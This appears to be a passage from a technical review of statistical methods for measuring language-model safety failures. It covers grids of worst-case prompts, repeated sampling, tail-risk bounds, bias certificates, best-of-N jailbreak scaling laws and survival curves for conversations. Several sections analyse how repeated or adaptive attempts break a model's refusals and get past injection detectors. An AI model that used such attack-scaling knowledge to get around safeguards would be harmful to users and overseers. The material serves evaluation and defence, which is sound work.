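*p(b | a)* = (volume shared by both boxes)/(volume of *a*'s box)

If *a*'s box has a volume of 2, *b*'s has a volume of 12 and their overlap has a volume of 1.8, then *p(b | a)* is 0.9 but *p(a | b)* is 0.15. The distance between two points, by contrast, is the same in both directions.

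They trained the system on about 203,000 examples and used it to cluster prompts that 17 language models had answered. A cluster counted as a weakness if a model's average score there was at or below roughly its 25th percentile. Boxes produced 7.7% more weak clusters than points did, and 13.5% more when larger clusters counted for more. The box hierarchy also placed the more specific of two similar prompts at a deeper level 68% of the time, compared with 53% for points and 50% for chance.

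Finding more weak clusters isn't always better, because one weakness can appear as several small clusters or at several levels of the hierarchy. Bhuiya and colleagues didn't ask human experts to check whether the extra clusters were useful. The scores also measured response quality, not safety. The result on specificity is stronger and suggests that a map of safety prompts should include how specific a request is as well as its topic.

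### The worst prompt in every cell

Trees and boxes organize prompts a tester already has, while *quality-diversity search* creates new ones with the aim of spreading them over a map. The usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the map into cells and stores the highest-scoring prompt found in each. It repeatedly picks a stored prompt, changes it, tests the new version, and stores that version in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt.

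Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, used this method to find prompts that helped models answer correctly. The axes of their map were the number of worked examples in a prompt and the number of reasoning steps it specified. They ran the search on seven tasks with four small models, 28 combinations in all. Successful prompts filled more than 60% of the map in 21 combinations, while random search reached that level in six. On a logic task they filled only 20%, because only prompts without examples worked well, a pattern that a search for the single best prompt wouldn't reveal.

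A safety tester can keep the prompt that gets the worst response instead of the best. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues did this for three models released in 2024 and 2025. They sorted prompts into a 25 × 25 grid by two features of how a prompt presents its request. Two other language models scored each response from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score became the prompt's score. The search started with 100 prompts and made 15,000 more queries to each model.

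| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 625 | 394 | 227 | 452 |
| Cells with a score above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The three maps differ greatly. Llama-3-8B scored high almost everywhere, while GPT-OSS-20B's high scores were concentrated in particular areas and mixed with low ones. Munshi and colleagues take this as evidence that failures form extended regions instead of isolated points.

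But the maps record only the worst result in each cell, so they don't show failure rates. The 15,000 queries over 394 cells average about 38 per cell. If every prompt had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, 38 independent queries per cell would produce at least one such score in about 32% of cells. The true figure could be higher because the search returns to prompts like those that scored high. A solid block of bad cells could therefore come from a model that usually responds safely in all of them.

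The choice of cutoff also matters. No cell for GPT-5-Mini scored above the cutoff of 0.50, so none counted as unsafe. But the average was 0.47, so at least 40% of the filled cells would have counted as unsafe with a cutoff of 0.45.

Empty cells are hard to interpret, as they were for generated datasets in an instance space, because they depend on the search method as well as the model. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites filled 227 cells. A different search method with the same number of queries filled 395, but only 73 of them had a score above 0.5, half as many as MAP-Elites found.

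### Which clean prompts to test again

A tester who wants failure rates has to sample the same prompt repeatedly. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied how to do this with a limited number of responses. They gave 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts to two small models, first with five responses per prompt and then, in a separate run, with 150.

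| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate with 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate with 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 responses | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in the first run that failed in the second | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |

The average barely changed, but the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the mean over thousands of prompts, but they missed many of the prompts that can cause failures.

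Broadwater and Broadwater then asked whether they could use the first run's results to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. They trained a model on those results, using each prompt's embedding and 35 simple text features, such as length and readability. They always tested the model on groups of prompts it hadn't seen in training, so that it couldn't rely on recognizing close variants.

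Of the 493 clean Qwen prompts that the model ranked in the riskiest 10%, 201 failed in the second run, compared with about 79 expected in a random selection of the same size. Testing these prompts took 73,950 responses, or about 370 per failing prompt found, compared with about 930 per failing prompt when testing all the clean prompts. For Gemma, the riskiest 10% contained 1.87 times as many failing prompts as a random selection.

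For Qwen, ranking the clean prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed found 2.40 times as many failures as chance, compared with 2.54 for the much more complex trained model. This is good evidence that failures cluster among similar prompts, at least on this benchmark.

The ranking helps find failures, but it doesn't show that the remaining prompts are safe, because about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%. The grader also made mistakes. A person who checked 200 responses agreed with only 81% of its failure labels. One wrong label among 150 responses is enough to make a safe prompt look risky, so some of the hidden failures may not be real.

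### What a safety footprint would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full instance space analysis of safety prompts for language models. The map by Munshi and colleagues looks similar, but they fixed its two axes in advance instead of choosing them from many features for their ability to explain failures. They also didn't estimate which empty areas could contain prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater propose "reliability maps" to guide further testing but haven't built one.

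Driving software is still the closest example of the full method in safety testing. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues selected their 6,122 simulated tests from more than 32,000 so that half caused the car to leave its lane and half did not. This balance makes it easier to learn which features matter, but the share of failures on the map no longer reflects the share in the original collection. Researchers mapping safety prompts would face the same choice between a balanced sample and a random one, since a random sample might contain very few failures.

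To draw a footprint for a language model, a tester would first need features that can be measured from the prompt alone. The best features may depend on the model. In the study by Broadwater and Broadwater, the 35 text features alone found 2.48 times as many hidden failures as chance for Qwen, but only 1.12 times as many for Gemma. Embeddings were more consistent, at 2.44 for Qwen and 1.73 for Gemma. A map with the same axes for every model could therefore explain some models' failures much better than others'.

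The tester would also have to define good performance. Suppose a prompt counts as safe if its failure probability is below 1%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 responses to the prompt without a single failure (299 by the exact formula). With fewer, the upper bound on the failure probability is higher:

| Clean responses per prompt | 95% upper bound | Responses needed for 5,694 prompts |
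|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5,694 |
| 5 | 45% | 28,470 |
| 10 | 26% | 56,940 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 854,100 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,708,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17,082,000 |

A benchmark with one response per prompt doesn't provide enough data to map failure probabilities across prompts. At 95% confidence, one clean response rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and even 150 clean responses to a prompt are too few to show that its failure probability is below 1%.

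Many safe prompts would also fail this test. If a prompt's true failure probability is 0.5%, the chance of 299 clean responses in a row is only 22%. The tester would need more responses to show that such a prompt is under the limit. If 1,000 prompts each had a failure probability of exactly 1%, about 50 would pass by luck.

Sampling responses to every prompt is an impractical way to find very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe response that occurs once in a million samples, which ten responses to a prompt would have about a one in 100,000 chance of revealing. Its method predicts from the prompt how many responses a model is likely to produce before the first unsafe one.

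Combining results from neighboring prompts takes fewer responses. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random from one region of the map, samples one response to each and sees no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the region's average failure rate is below about 1%. This takes 300 responses for the whole region instead of 300 for every prompt. But the worst prompt in the region could still fail far more often than the average. If one prompt in 1,000 always fails, the tester has a 74% chance of missing it and marking the region as safe.

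## Severity as well as frequency, 2023 to 2026

A failure rate counts a rude reply and a catastrophe equally, and so does a map of weak regions if it doesn't weight failures by severity. Since 2023, several groups have evaluated language model responses using measures that investors use for large financial losses. They have also calculated what one can prove about a model's worst responses from a sample of its responses.

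These methods give each response a *loss score* that measures how bad it is, with 0 for a harmless response. Researchers then summarize the distribution of loss scores over all inputs. The mean is one summary, but others focus on the worst cases.

### Two models with a mean loss of 0.109

Suppose two models, E and F, each produce 10,000 responses. Model E causes nine losses of 10 and one of 1,000, while Model F causes 1,090 losses of 1. Each model's losses total 1,090, so both have a mean loss of 0.109 per response.

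The *loss quantile* *Q(p)* is the loss that a share *p* of responses does not exceed. For the worst 1 − β of responses, the *expected shortfall*, which people in finance also call conditional value at risk, is

ES = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ *Q(p)* d*p*, with *p* running from β to 1

In a sample, this means sorting the responses by loss and averaging the worst ones. The average loss over the worst ten responses is 1,090/10 = 109 for Model E and 1 for Model F.

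| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Mean loss | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 99% loss quantile | 0 | 1 |
| 99.99% loss quantile | 10 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 10.9 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% | 109 | 1 |
| Mean loss without the single worst response | 0.009 | 0.109 |

The failure rate and the 99% quantile both make Model E look safer. Even its 99.99% quantile is only 10, because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, prefer expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst responses. The tester still has to choose that share, and a poor choice can hide the difference between the models. Over the worst 10.9% of responses, for example, both average 1.

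Model E's mean also depends almost entirely on one response. If the true chance of a loss of 1,000 is one in 10,000, a new sample of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no such loss, in which case its mean would be about 0.009. Averages of heavy-tailed search times were unreliable for the same reason.

### Putting a number on harm

The mean and expected shortfall depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Harmful text has no natural scale for those scores, unlike money or computing time. If Model E's worst response were scored 100 instead of 1,000, its mean loss would fall to 0.019, well below Model F's.

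Most safety benchmarks don't grade severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they examined distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. On a scale from 1 to 5, it's often unclear whether the step from 1 to 2 represents as large an increase in harm as the step from 4 to 5.

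Two recent graded tests appear in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). XGUARD grades the severity of responses about extremist content. Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, generates scenarios and measures both how often a specified behavior occurs and how severe it is.

A tester with graded results can publish the share of responses at or above each grade, which is a survival function for severity. This only requires the grades to be in the right order, and readers can apply their own weights to them. Calculating an expected shortfall requires the tester to decide how many grade 2 failures are as bad as one grade 5 failure.

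### Choosing a chatbot's instructions by its toxic responses

Developers often add a fixed set of instructions, called a system prompt, to every user's query, and they tend to choose the one with the best average score on test queries. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, first remove the candidates that might have an unacceptable tail:

1. Run the model with each candidate on a sample of queries and score every response, usually from 0 to 1.
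2. Use the scores to calculate an upper bound on a chosen measure, such as a loss quantile or the expected shortfall.
3. Keep the candidates whose upper bound is within a set limit.

With 95% confidence, every candidate that passes will meet the limit over the whole input distribution. The other 5% allows for an unrepresentative sample. The bound is *distribution-free*, meaning that it assumes nothing about the shape of the loss distribution, but it does require the sample queries to be independent draws from the distribution the model will face in use.

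One simple way to get the bound uses an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in the 1950s. For every loss level, the tester records the share of the *n* sampled responses at or below it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these shares are within

ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true ones. For 3,500 responses and δ = 5%, ε is 2.3 percentage points. The true 92.5% quantile is therefore no higher than the 94.8% quantile of the sample. Beyond the 97.7% quantile, the inequality gives no limit except the top of the scale. Zollo and colleagues mostly used a method that gives tighter bounds near the extremes.

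The main experiment tested 20 candidate system prompts on 3,500 queries to an 11-billion-parameter chatbot. To pass the safety check, a prompt needed 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses would have a toxicity of 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt with the best average helpfulness broke this limit on new queries, while the most helpful prompt that had passed the check met it. Both told the model to be a helpful chatbot, but one also told it to be friendly and the other to be kind, so a developer could hardly have guessed which was riskier.

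This experiment limited only a quantile. The remaining 7.5% of responses, or 75,000 in every million, could have any toxicity up to 1.

Zollo and colleagues also used the method to control how unevenly losses fall on different people. When a model summarized patients' medical questions, a candidate that met a limit on inequality spread its errors more evenly than the candidate with the best average quality, but its own average quality was somewhat lower.

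### A limit on the worst tenth

Chen and colleagues bounded expected shortfall itself and used the bound to filter a model's responses. They treat human ratings as the true losses. People can't rate every response before a user sees it, so an automated scorer has to decide which responses to let through. The method uses human ratings to set the scorer's cutoff:

1. Sample several responses to each of *n* prompts and have people rate them all.
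2. For each possible cutoff, keep the responses that the automated scorer rates below it, and record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt.
3. Calculate the expected shortfall of these worst ratings over the prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cutoff at which the total is within the limit, provided that it is also within the limit at every lower cutoff.

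In use, the model produces responses until one scores below the cutoff. A poor scorer makes the model discard more responses but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because the human ratings determine the cutoff.

For 95% confidence, the margin in step 3 is

1.645 × *s*/((1 − β)√*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the losses after the tester raises every loss below the β quantile to that quantile.

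The experiment used 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B. Chen and colleagues set the cutoff on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%. They limited the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% to values between 0.15 and 0.35. The method met these limits on the test prompts and needed fewer responses per answer than two more cautious versions, one of which used the inequality above. The experiment used no human ratings. An existing toxicity scorer supplied scores in their place, and deliberately biased copies of it served as the automated scorer.

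The guarantee is also asymptotic, so the confidence approaches 95% only as the number of prompts grows. For a model like E, 10,000 responses would be far too few. Its true expected shortfall over the worst 1% is 10.9, but in a sample without a loss of 1,000, the estimate would be about 0.9 and the margin about 0.5, for an upper bound of 1.4. The bound would fail this way in 37% of samples, when it should fail in only 5%. Expected shortfall is much easier to bound for toxicity scores that can't exceed 1 and are averaged over at least a tenth of the prompts.

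Developers can also train a model to reduce its expected shortfall. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single model so that the operator can adjust its aversion to severe losses during use.

### Certificates from 50 samples

A tester who writes the rule for generating prompts knows the input distribution exactly and can draw independent samples from it. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) use such rules to produce *certificates*, which are confidence intervals for the probability of a good response. The rule can cover far more prompts than anyone could list, and some will almost certainly get a bad response, so they ask how likely a bad response is instead of whether one exists.

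Each test put randomly generated text before a set of prompts that differed only in the demographic group they mentioned. An automated grader checked whether the model treated the groups differently. Each certificate gave an exact 95% interval calculated from 50 sampled sets.

On 250 prompts about professions, GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.8% of the time without added text. With text from one of the distributions added, its certificates averaged 80% to 96%. Mistral 7B fell from 100% to between 22% and 42%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed between 92% and 100%.

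Even if all 50 samples are clean, the interval runs from 93% to 100%. It doesn't account for the grader's mistakes, and this grader agreed with people in only 76% of cases.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended certificates to conversations. They wrote four rules for drawing a series of questions in each of 68 scenarios about cybercrime or about chemical and biological weapons. The next question could depend on the model's last reply because the distribution included the rule for choosing it. They sampled 50 conversations for each rule and scenario, and GPT-4o judged whether any response revealed the dangerous information.

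Under one rule for the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for the probability of such a response was 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0% to 7% for Amazon's Nova Premier. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 3% to 21% under that rule but 20% to 47% under another.

Wang and colleagues compared the certificates with tests on fixed questions. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certificate's lower limit was more than 5 points above the failure rate on single questions in 157 of 160 cases. A conversation gives the model several chances to fail, which probably explains much of this gap. When the comparison used fixed conversations, the number of such cases fell to 22.

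*BEAVER* (2025) calculates firm bounds on the risk for each sampled prompt, then uses the sample to estimate the probability that a random prompt's risk is above a threshold. This probability is close to the survival function of per-prompt failure probabilities at that threshold.

Wang and colleagues call the failures catastrophic, but their grader gives every failure a score of 1, so the certificates bound how often failures occur, not how severe they are. A tester could instead score failures by severity with a graded loss, but 50 samples would reveal little about the worst responses, since an average of only 0.5 would fall in the worst 1%.

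### Losses that no sample contains

All these bounds hold only for the stated input distribution, and estimates can differ widely between distributions. Eshra and colleagues measured severity by response length, because very long responses waste computing power, and estimated the probability that a response would reach 20,000 tokens. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with one way of generating random prompts and 0.93% with another. They warn that neither method estimates how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use.

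Zollo and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a correction for a known change in the queries. They had toxicity scores for responses to ordinary queries, but only the text of 38,961 queries that people had written to provoke harmful responses. They estimated how much more common each ordinary query would be in the hostile set and resampled the scored data to match. The uncorrected upper bound on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was about 19 times the actual value. The correction also needs a sample of the new queries, which developers won't have for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

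They answer the objection by saying it's unclear how anyone could offer a useful bound with no data from the new distribution. They also argue that a release with even a loose bound is more responsible and transparent than one without. This is a good reply to someone who would otherwise rely on a plain average, since an average depends on the same assumption about the inputs, and that assumption usually goes unstated.

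It doesn't help with losses larger than any in the sample. Suppose 10,000 independent responses contain no loss at all. By the rule of three, up to 0.03% of responses could still be harmful, and the data contain no information about how harmful. The upper bound on the mean loss is then 0.03% of the highest possible score:

| Highest possible loss | Bound on mean loss | Bound on expected shortfall, worst 1% |
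|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 30,000 |
| No maximum | None | None |

Zollo et al. and Chen et al. both assume that scores have a maximum. That is reasonable for toxicity ratings, but a scale that stops at 1 gives an insult and a disaster the same score if both reach the maximum. For catastrophic losses, the bound depends mainly on the maximum the tester chose.

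A developer can sometimes impose a real maximum on harm by restricting what the model can do. If an agent can't spend more than $500 on a task and makes no wrongful purchases in 10,000 independent tasks, its average loss from such purchases is at most about $0.15 per task, with 95% confidence, as long as future tasks come from the same distribution.

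## Repeated attempts on the same prompt, 2024 to 2026

A user who wants a harmful response can send the same request again after a refusal. Because language models generate text partly at random, a model may refuse a request 50 times and comply on the 51st. The number of attempts until the first harmful response corresponds to the running time of a randomized search algorithm, where the request is the problem instance, each attempt is a step, and the harmful response is the solution.

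Suppose each attempt at a request has the same failure probability *p*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the model has not failed after *k* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ ≈ e^(−*kp*)

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that if *p*, the chance of failure on each attempt, is 1%, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the 400th attempt than on the first. This rise follows the same exponential curve that Hoos and Stützle found for local search on individual formulas.

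The *attack success rate at N* is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts gets a harmful response. Plotted against *N*, it is the average of the curves for the individual requests, and in 2024 two research groups found that this average has a quite different shape from the individual curves.

### A power law made of exponentials

Brown and colleagues gave language models 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. Hughes and colleagues made up to 10,000 attempts to get a harmful response to each of 159 requests. In both cases, the average success rate after *k* attempts, *A(k)*, roughly followed

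−ln *A(k)* ≈ *ak*^(−*b*)

When *A(k)* is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so that share falls as a power of *k*. For GPT-4o, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts, 79% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. If every request had the same *p*, a success rate of 55% after 100 attempts would imply 99.97% after 1,000.

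Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the way *p* varies between requests. Let *f(p)* be the density of *p* over the requests. The share still unbroken after *k* attempts is

*U(k)* = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *f(p)* d*p*

For large *k*, the factor (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to zero unless *p* is around 1/*k* or smaller. Only the requests that almost never succeed still count. Suppose the density near zero is about *Cp*^(*b*−1). Substituting *u* = *kp* gives

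*U(k)* ≈ ∫₀^∞ *Cp*^(*b*−1) e^(−*kp*) d*p* = *Ck*^(−*b*) ∫₀^∞ *u*^(*b*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u* = *C*Γ(*b*)*k*^(−*b*)

The last integral is the gamma function Γ(*b*), which doesn't depend on *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent *b* is possible only if the density has this form near zero.

If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, *b* = 1 and *U(k)* is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), so 1% of requests remain unbroken after 99 attempts. If *b* is below 1, requests are concentrated near *p* = 0 and the unbroken share falls more slowly. If every request has a *p* above some positive minimum, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

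The number of attempts needed for a randomly chosen request therefore has a heavy tail with exponent *b*. For harmful requests, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini. All are below 1, so if the power law continued indefinitely, the mean number of attempts would be infinite. Unlike the heavy tails of backtrack search, this tail comes from averaging over requests, so restarting doesn't remove it.

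### 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on data from both groups. They used 128 of the mathematics problems, which seven Pythia models had tried to solve, and all 159 harmful requests. On each problem and request, the success rate approached 100% exponentially, even where the average followed a power law.

This check on individual requests is weaker than it looks. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the success rate after *k* attempts as

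1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. This is the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one success. It gives a nearly exponential curve when *k* is much smaller than *n*, in whatever order the successes came, so it can't reveal whether later attempts depended on earlier ones.

The distribution of *p* is better evidence. For most models, it had the concentration of values near zero that a power law requires. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average success rate rose faster than any power law. All 159 requests succeeded on that model within the 10,000-attempt limit, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the rise.

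The data are also less complete for harmful requests than for mathematics. Hughes and colleagues made attempts in batches of 60 and stopped once a request succeeded, so each estimate of *p* may rest on very few successes. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less closely for harmful requests than for mathematics.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that requests pile up near zero in this way because people design benchmarks to have a spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results with a striking pattern. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model, and the same model could have a different exponent on another benchmark.

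### Two sets of requests that average 9.1%

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

*p*^(α−1)(1 − *p*)^(β−1)

The parameter α sets the shape near zero and β the shape near one. The mean is α/(α + β), and for large *N* the attack success rate is approximately

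1 − (Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)) *N*^(−α)

so α plays the part of the exponent *b*.

If *p* follows a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution in one set of requests and a Beta(4, 40) distribution in another, its mean is 9.1% in both sets, but it varies much more in the first.

| Attempts per request | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(4, 40) | Every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 57.9% | 61.4% |
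| 100 | 73.6% | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the first set, 12% of requests have a *p* below 0.1%. In the second, only about one in eight million does. To break 95% of the requests, an attacker would need about 6,600 attempts on each request in the first set but only 47 in the second. (Feng and colleagues remark that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

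After *k* failed attempts on a request, the next attempt succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β + *k*). After 100 failed attempts, this probability falls from 9.1% to 0.4% in the first set and to 2.8% in the second. It falls because the easy cases drop out first, as in Hoos and Stützle's averaged run-time curves.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the result from 100. They estimate α from the number of successes on each request, then calculate

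*A(N)* ≈ 1 − (1 − *A(n)*)(*n*/*N*)^α

where *n* is the number of attempts already made. For the first set above, *A*(100) is 73.6%, and the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.264 × 0.1^0.4, or 89.5%. The exact answer is 89.4%.

They tested the method on the same 159 requests with three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders, for 12 combinations in total. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of them for each forecast. The 12 errors in the results average 1.66 percentage points, which matches the abstract, but the introduction gives 1.25.

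A simpler method had an average error of 12.04 points. It calculates 1 − (1 − *p̂*)ᴺ for each request, where *p̂* is the share of the 100 attempts that succeeded, and averages the results. Any request with no success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of zero however large *N* is, although its true success rate could easily be 1%.

The better method still underestimated the true rate in nine of the 12 combinations, and a safety tester would rather overestimate it. In the worst case, the method predicted 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

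The Beta distribution passed a test of fit in nine combinations, failed in two and was marginal in one. Using it also means assuming that every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which some requests never succeed, so the success rate levels off below 100%. A hundred failed attempts can't distinguish such a request from one with a *p* of 0.01%, which would fail all hundred 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues could check forecasts up to 1,000 attempts, so the forecasts are well supported in that range, but a forecast for a million would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

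Estimating the shape of the distribution requires repeated attempts at each request, unlike estimating the average. In a simulation with a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution and 10,000 total attempts, the estimate of the shape parameter α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

### The weaker attack leads by 15 attempts

A ranking based on single attempts can also be wrong. Feng and colleagues compared two of the attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini, using the same grader.

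| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Fitted β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Success rate at one attempt, from the fit | 27% | 15% |
| Measured success rate at 1,000 attempts | 75.2% | 92.6% |

The first method was ahead after one attempt, but the second was ahead after 15. According to the fitted values, the first method nearly always works on many requests and almost never works on many others, so repeating it adds little. The second rarely works on the first attempt, but there are fewer requests on which it almost never works. The better method depends on the time available, as it does for search algorithms whose run-time curves cross.

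Grader errors matter more as attempts accumulate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that if a grader wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ. If *f* is 0.1%, 63% of the requests that never got a harmful response would count as broken after 1,000 attempts. Such errors also give every request a measured *p* of at least *f*, which would hide a cluster of requests whose true *p* is near zero. In Feng and colleagues' results, one method's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B after 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one grader and 88.0% with the other.

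### The two ends of the distribution

The requests that shape the curve at large *N* are not the ones that cause most failures in ordinary use. Suppose a test has 100 requests. Ten have a high *p*, 80 have a *p* of 1%, and ten are very resistant. The developer can change the model in one of two ways:

| | Original model | Riskiest ten improved | Most resistant ten weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* of the riskiest ten | 50% | 5% | 50% |
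| *p* of the most resistant ten | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Average failure rate at one attempt | 5.80% | 1.30% | 5.81% |
| Attack success rate at 1,000 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% |

The first change prevents 78% of the failures among users who ask once, but it makes no visible difference after 1,000 attempts, because by then even a request with a *p* of 5% is almost certain to succeed. The second change barely affects the average but matters a lot to a persistent attacker. A developer who wants to predict failures among ordinary users should therefore study the riskiest prompts, which are at the opposite end of the distribution from the requests that determine the power law.

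*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliably an attack works by counting a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed, which happens with probability *pᵏ*. The result depends on the requests most likely to produce harmful responses, so the ranking of the two Beta distributions reverses. With five attempts, 0.21% of requests from Beta(0.4, 4) would count as broken, compared with 0.003% from Beta(4, 40). The usual, less strict rule suits an attacker who needs only one harmful response.

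Feng and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't care which harmful response they get and picks a new request at random for every attempt. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is then 1 − (1 − μ)ᴺ, where μ is the mean of *p*, and the rest of the distribution doesn't matter. This chance is 61% after ten attempts for both Beta distributions.

### Attackers who learn from each attempt

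These formulas all assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. That is reasonable for a program that repeatedly samples the same prompt, but a person or program that studies each refusal can improve. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and grows by a tenth of its value after every failed attempt. After 40 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%, compared with 33% if *p* stays at 1%.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) provides evidence that attempts depend on one another. It followed an automated attacker over 24 rounds and compared each attempt with the most similar attempt on the same behavior in the previous round. In rounds 2 to 12, attempts succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often if that earlier attempt had succeeded. The attacker also produced 1.3 to 1.6 times as many attempts close to earlier successes as expected by chance.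 A forecast that treats these attempts as independent could therefore be too low, although the comparison doesn't show how many fewer attempts the attacker needed.

Results from human attackers are harder to interpret. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports on a contest in which teams could revise their submissions as they tried to get past several defenses. Teams that eventually succeeded had made an average of 89 failed submissions against text classifiers (standard deviation 426) and 506 against a language model that acted as a detector (standard deviation 948). If every team had the same small, constant chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the mean. The larger spread could come from differences in skill between teams, from learning, or from both. The averages also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate how many submissions a typical team would need.

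### Conversations as survival times

In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so turns are clearly not repeated attempts at a fixed prompt. Several groups have instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. The central quantity is the *hazard* *h(t)*, the chance of a first failure at turn *t* if there has been none before. The chance of no failure through turn *t* is

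*S(t)* = (1 − *h*(1))(1 − *h*(2)) … (1 − *h(t)*)

The Kaplan–Meier estimator replaces each hazard with the observed share of failures among the conversations still going. Suppose ten of 100 conversations fail at the first turn, 20 users then leave, and seven of the remaining 70 conversations fail at the second turn. The estimated chance of completing both turns without a failure is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Counting the 20 departures as safe would give 83%. If nobody leaves early, the estimate equals the share of conversations without a failure.

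*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used this method on ten-turn conversations to compare models that handle both images and text. A conversation counted as failed at the first turn whose safety score was below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3. The original model's survival curve fell quickly, often to below 50%, while a version with additional safety training failed later or not at all, a delay that a single failure rate would not show.

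Failures may also come early. In *ADVERSA* (2026), four of 15 conversations produced a harmful response, three of them in the first round. This sample is too small to show whether persistence generally matters less than the opening message.

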